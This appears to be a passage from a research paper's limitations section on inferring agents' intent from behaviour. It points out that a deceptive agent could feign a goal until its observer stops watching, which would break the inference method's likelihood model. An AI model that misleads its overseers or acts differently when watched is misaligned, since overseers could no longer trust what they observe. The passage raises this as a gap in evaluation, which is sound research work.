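The agents in these experiments had no reason to hide their intent. An agent that benefited from misleading its observer could act as if it wanted red until the observer stopped watching. The softmax likelihood would then be systematically wrong, because it assumes that the agent chooses actions only for their effect on the task. High accuracy on cooperative agents, which includes every accuracy score for IDIL, doesn't show how accurate inference would be on deceptive agents.
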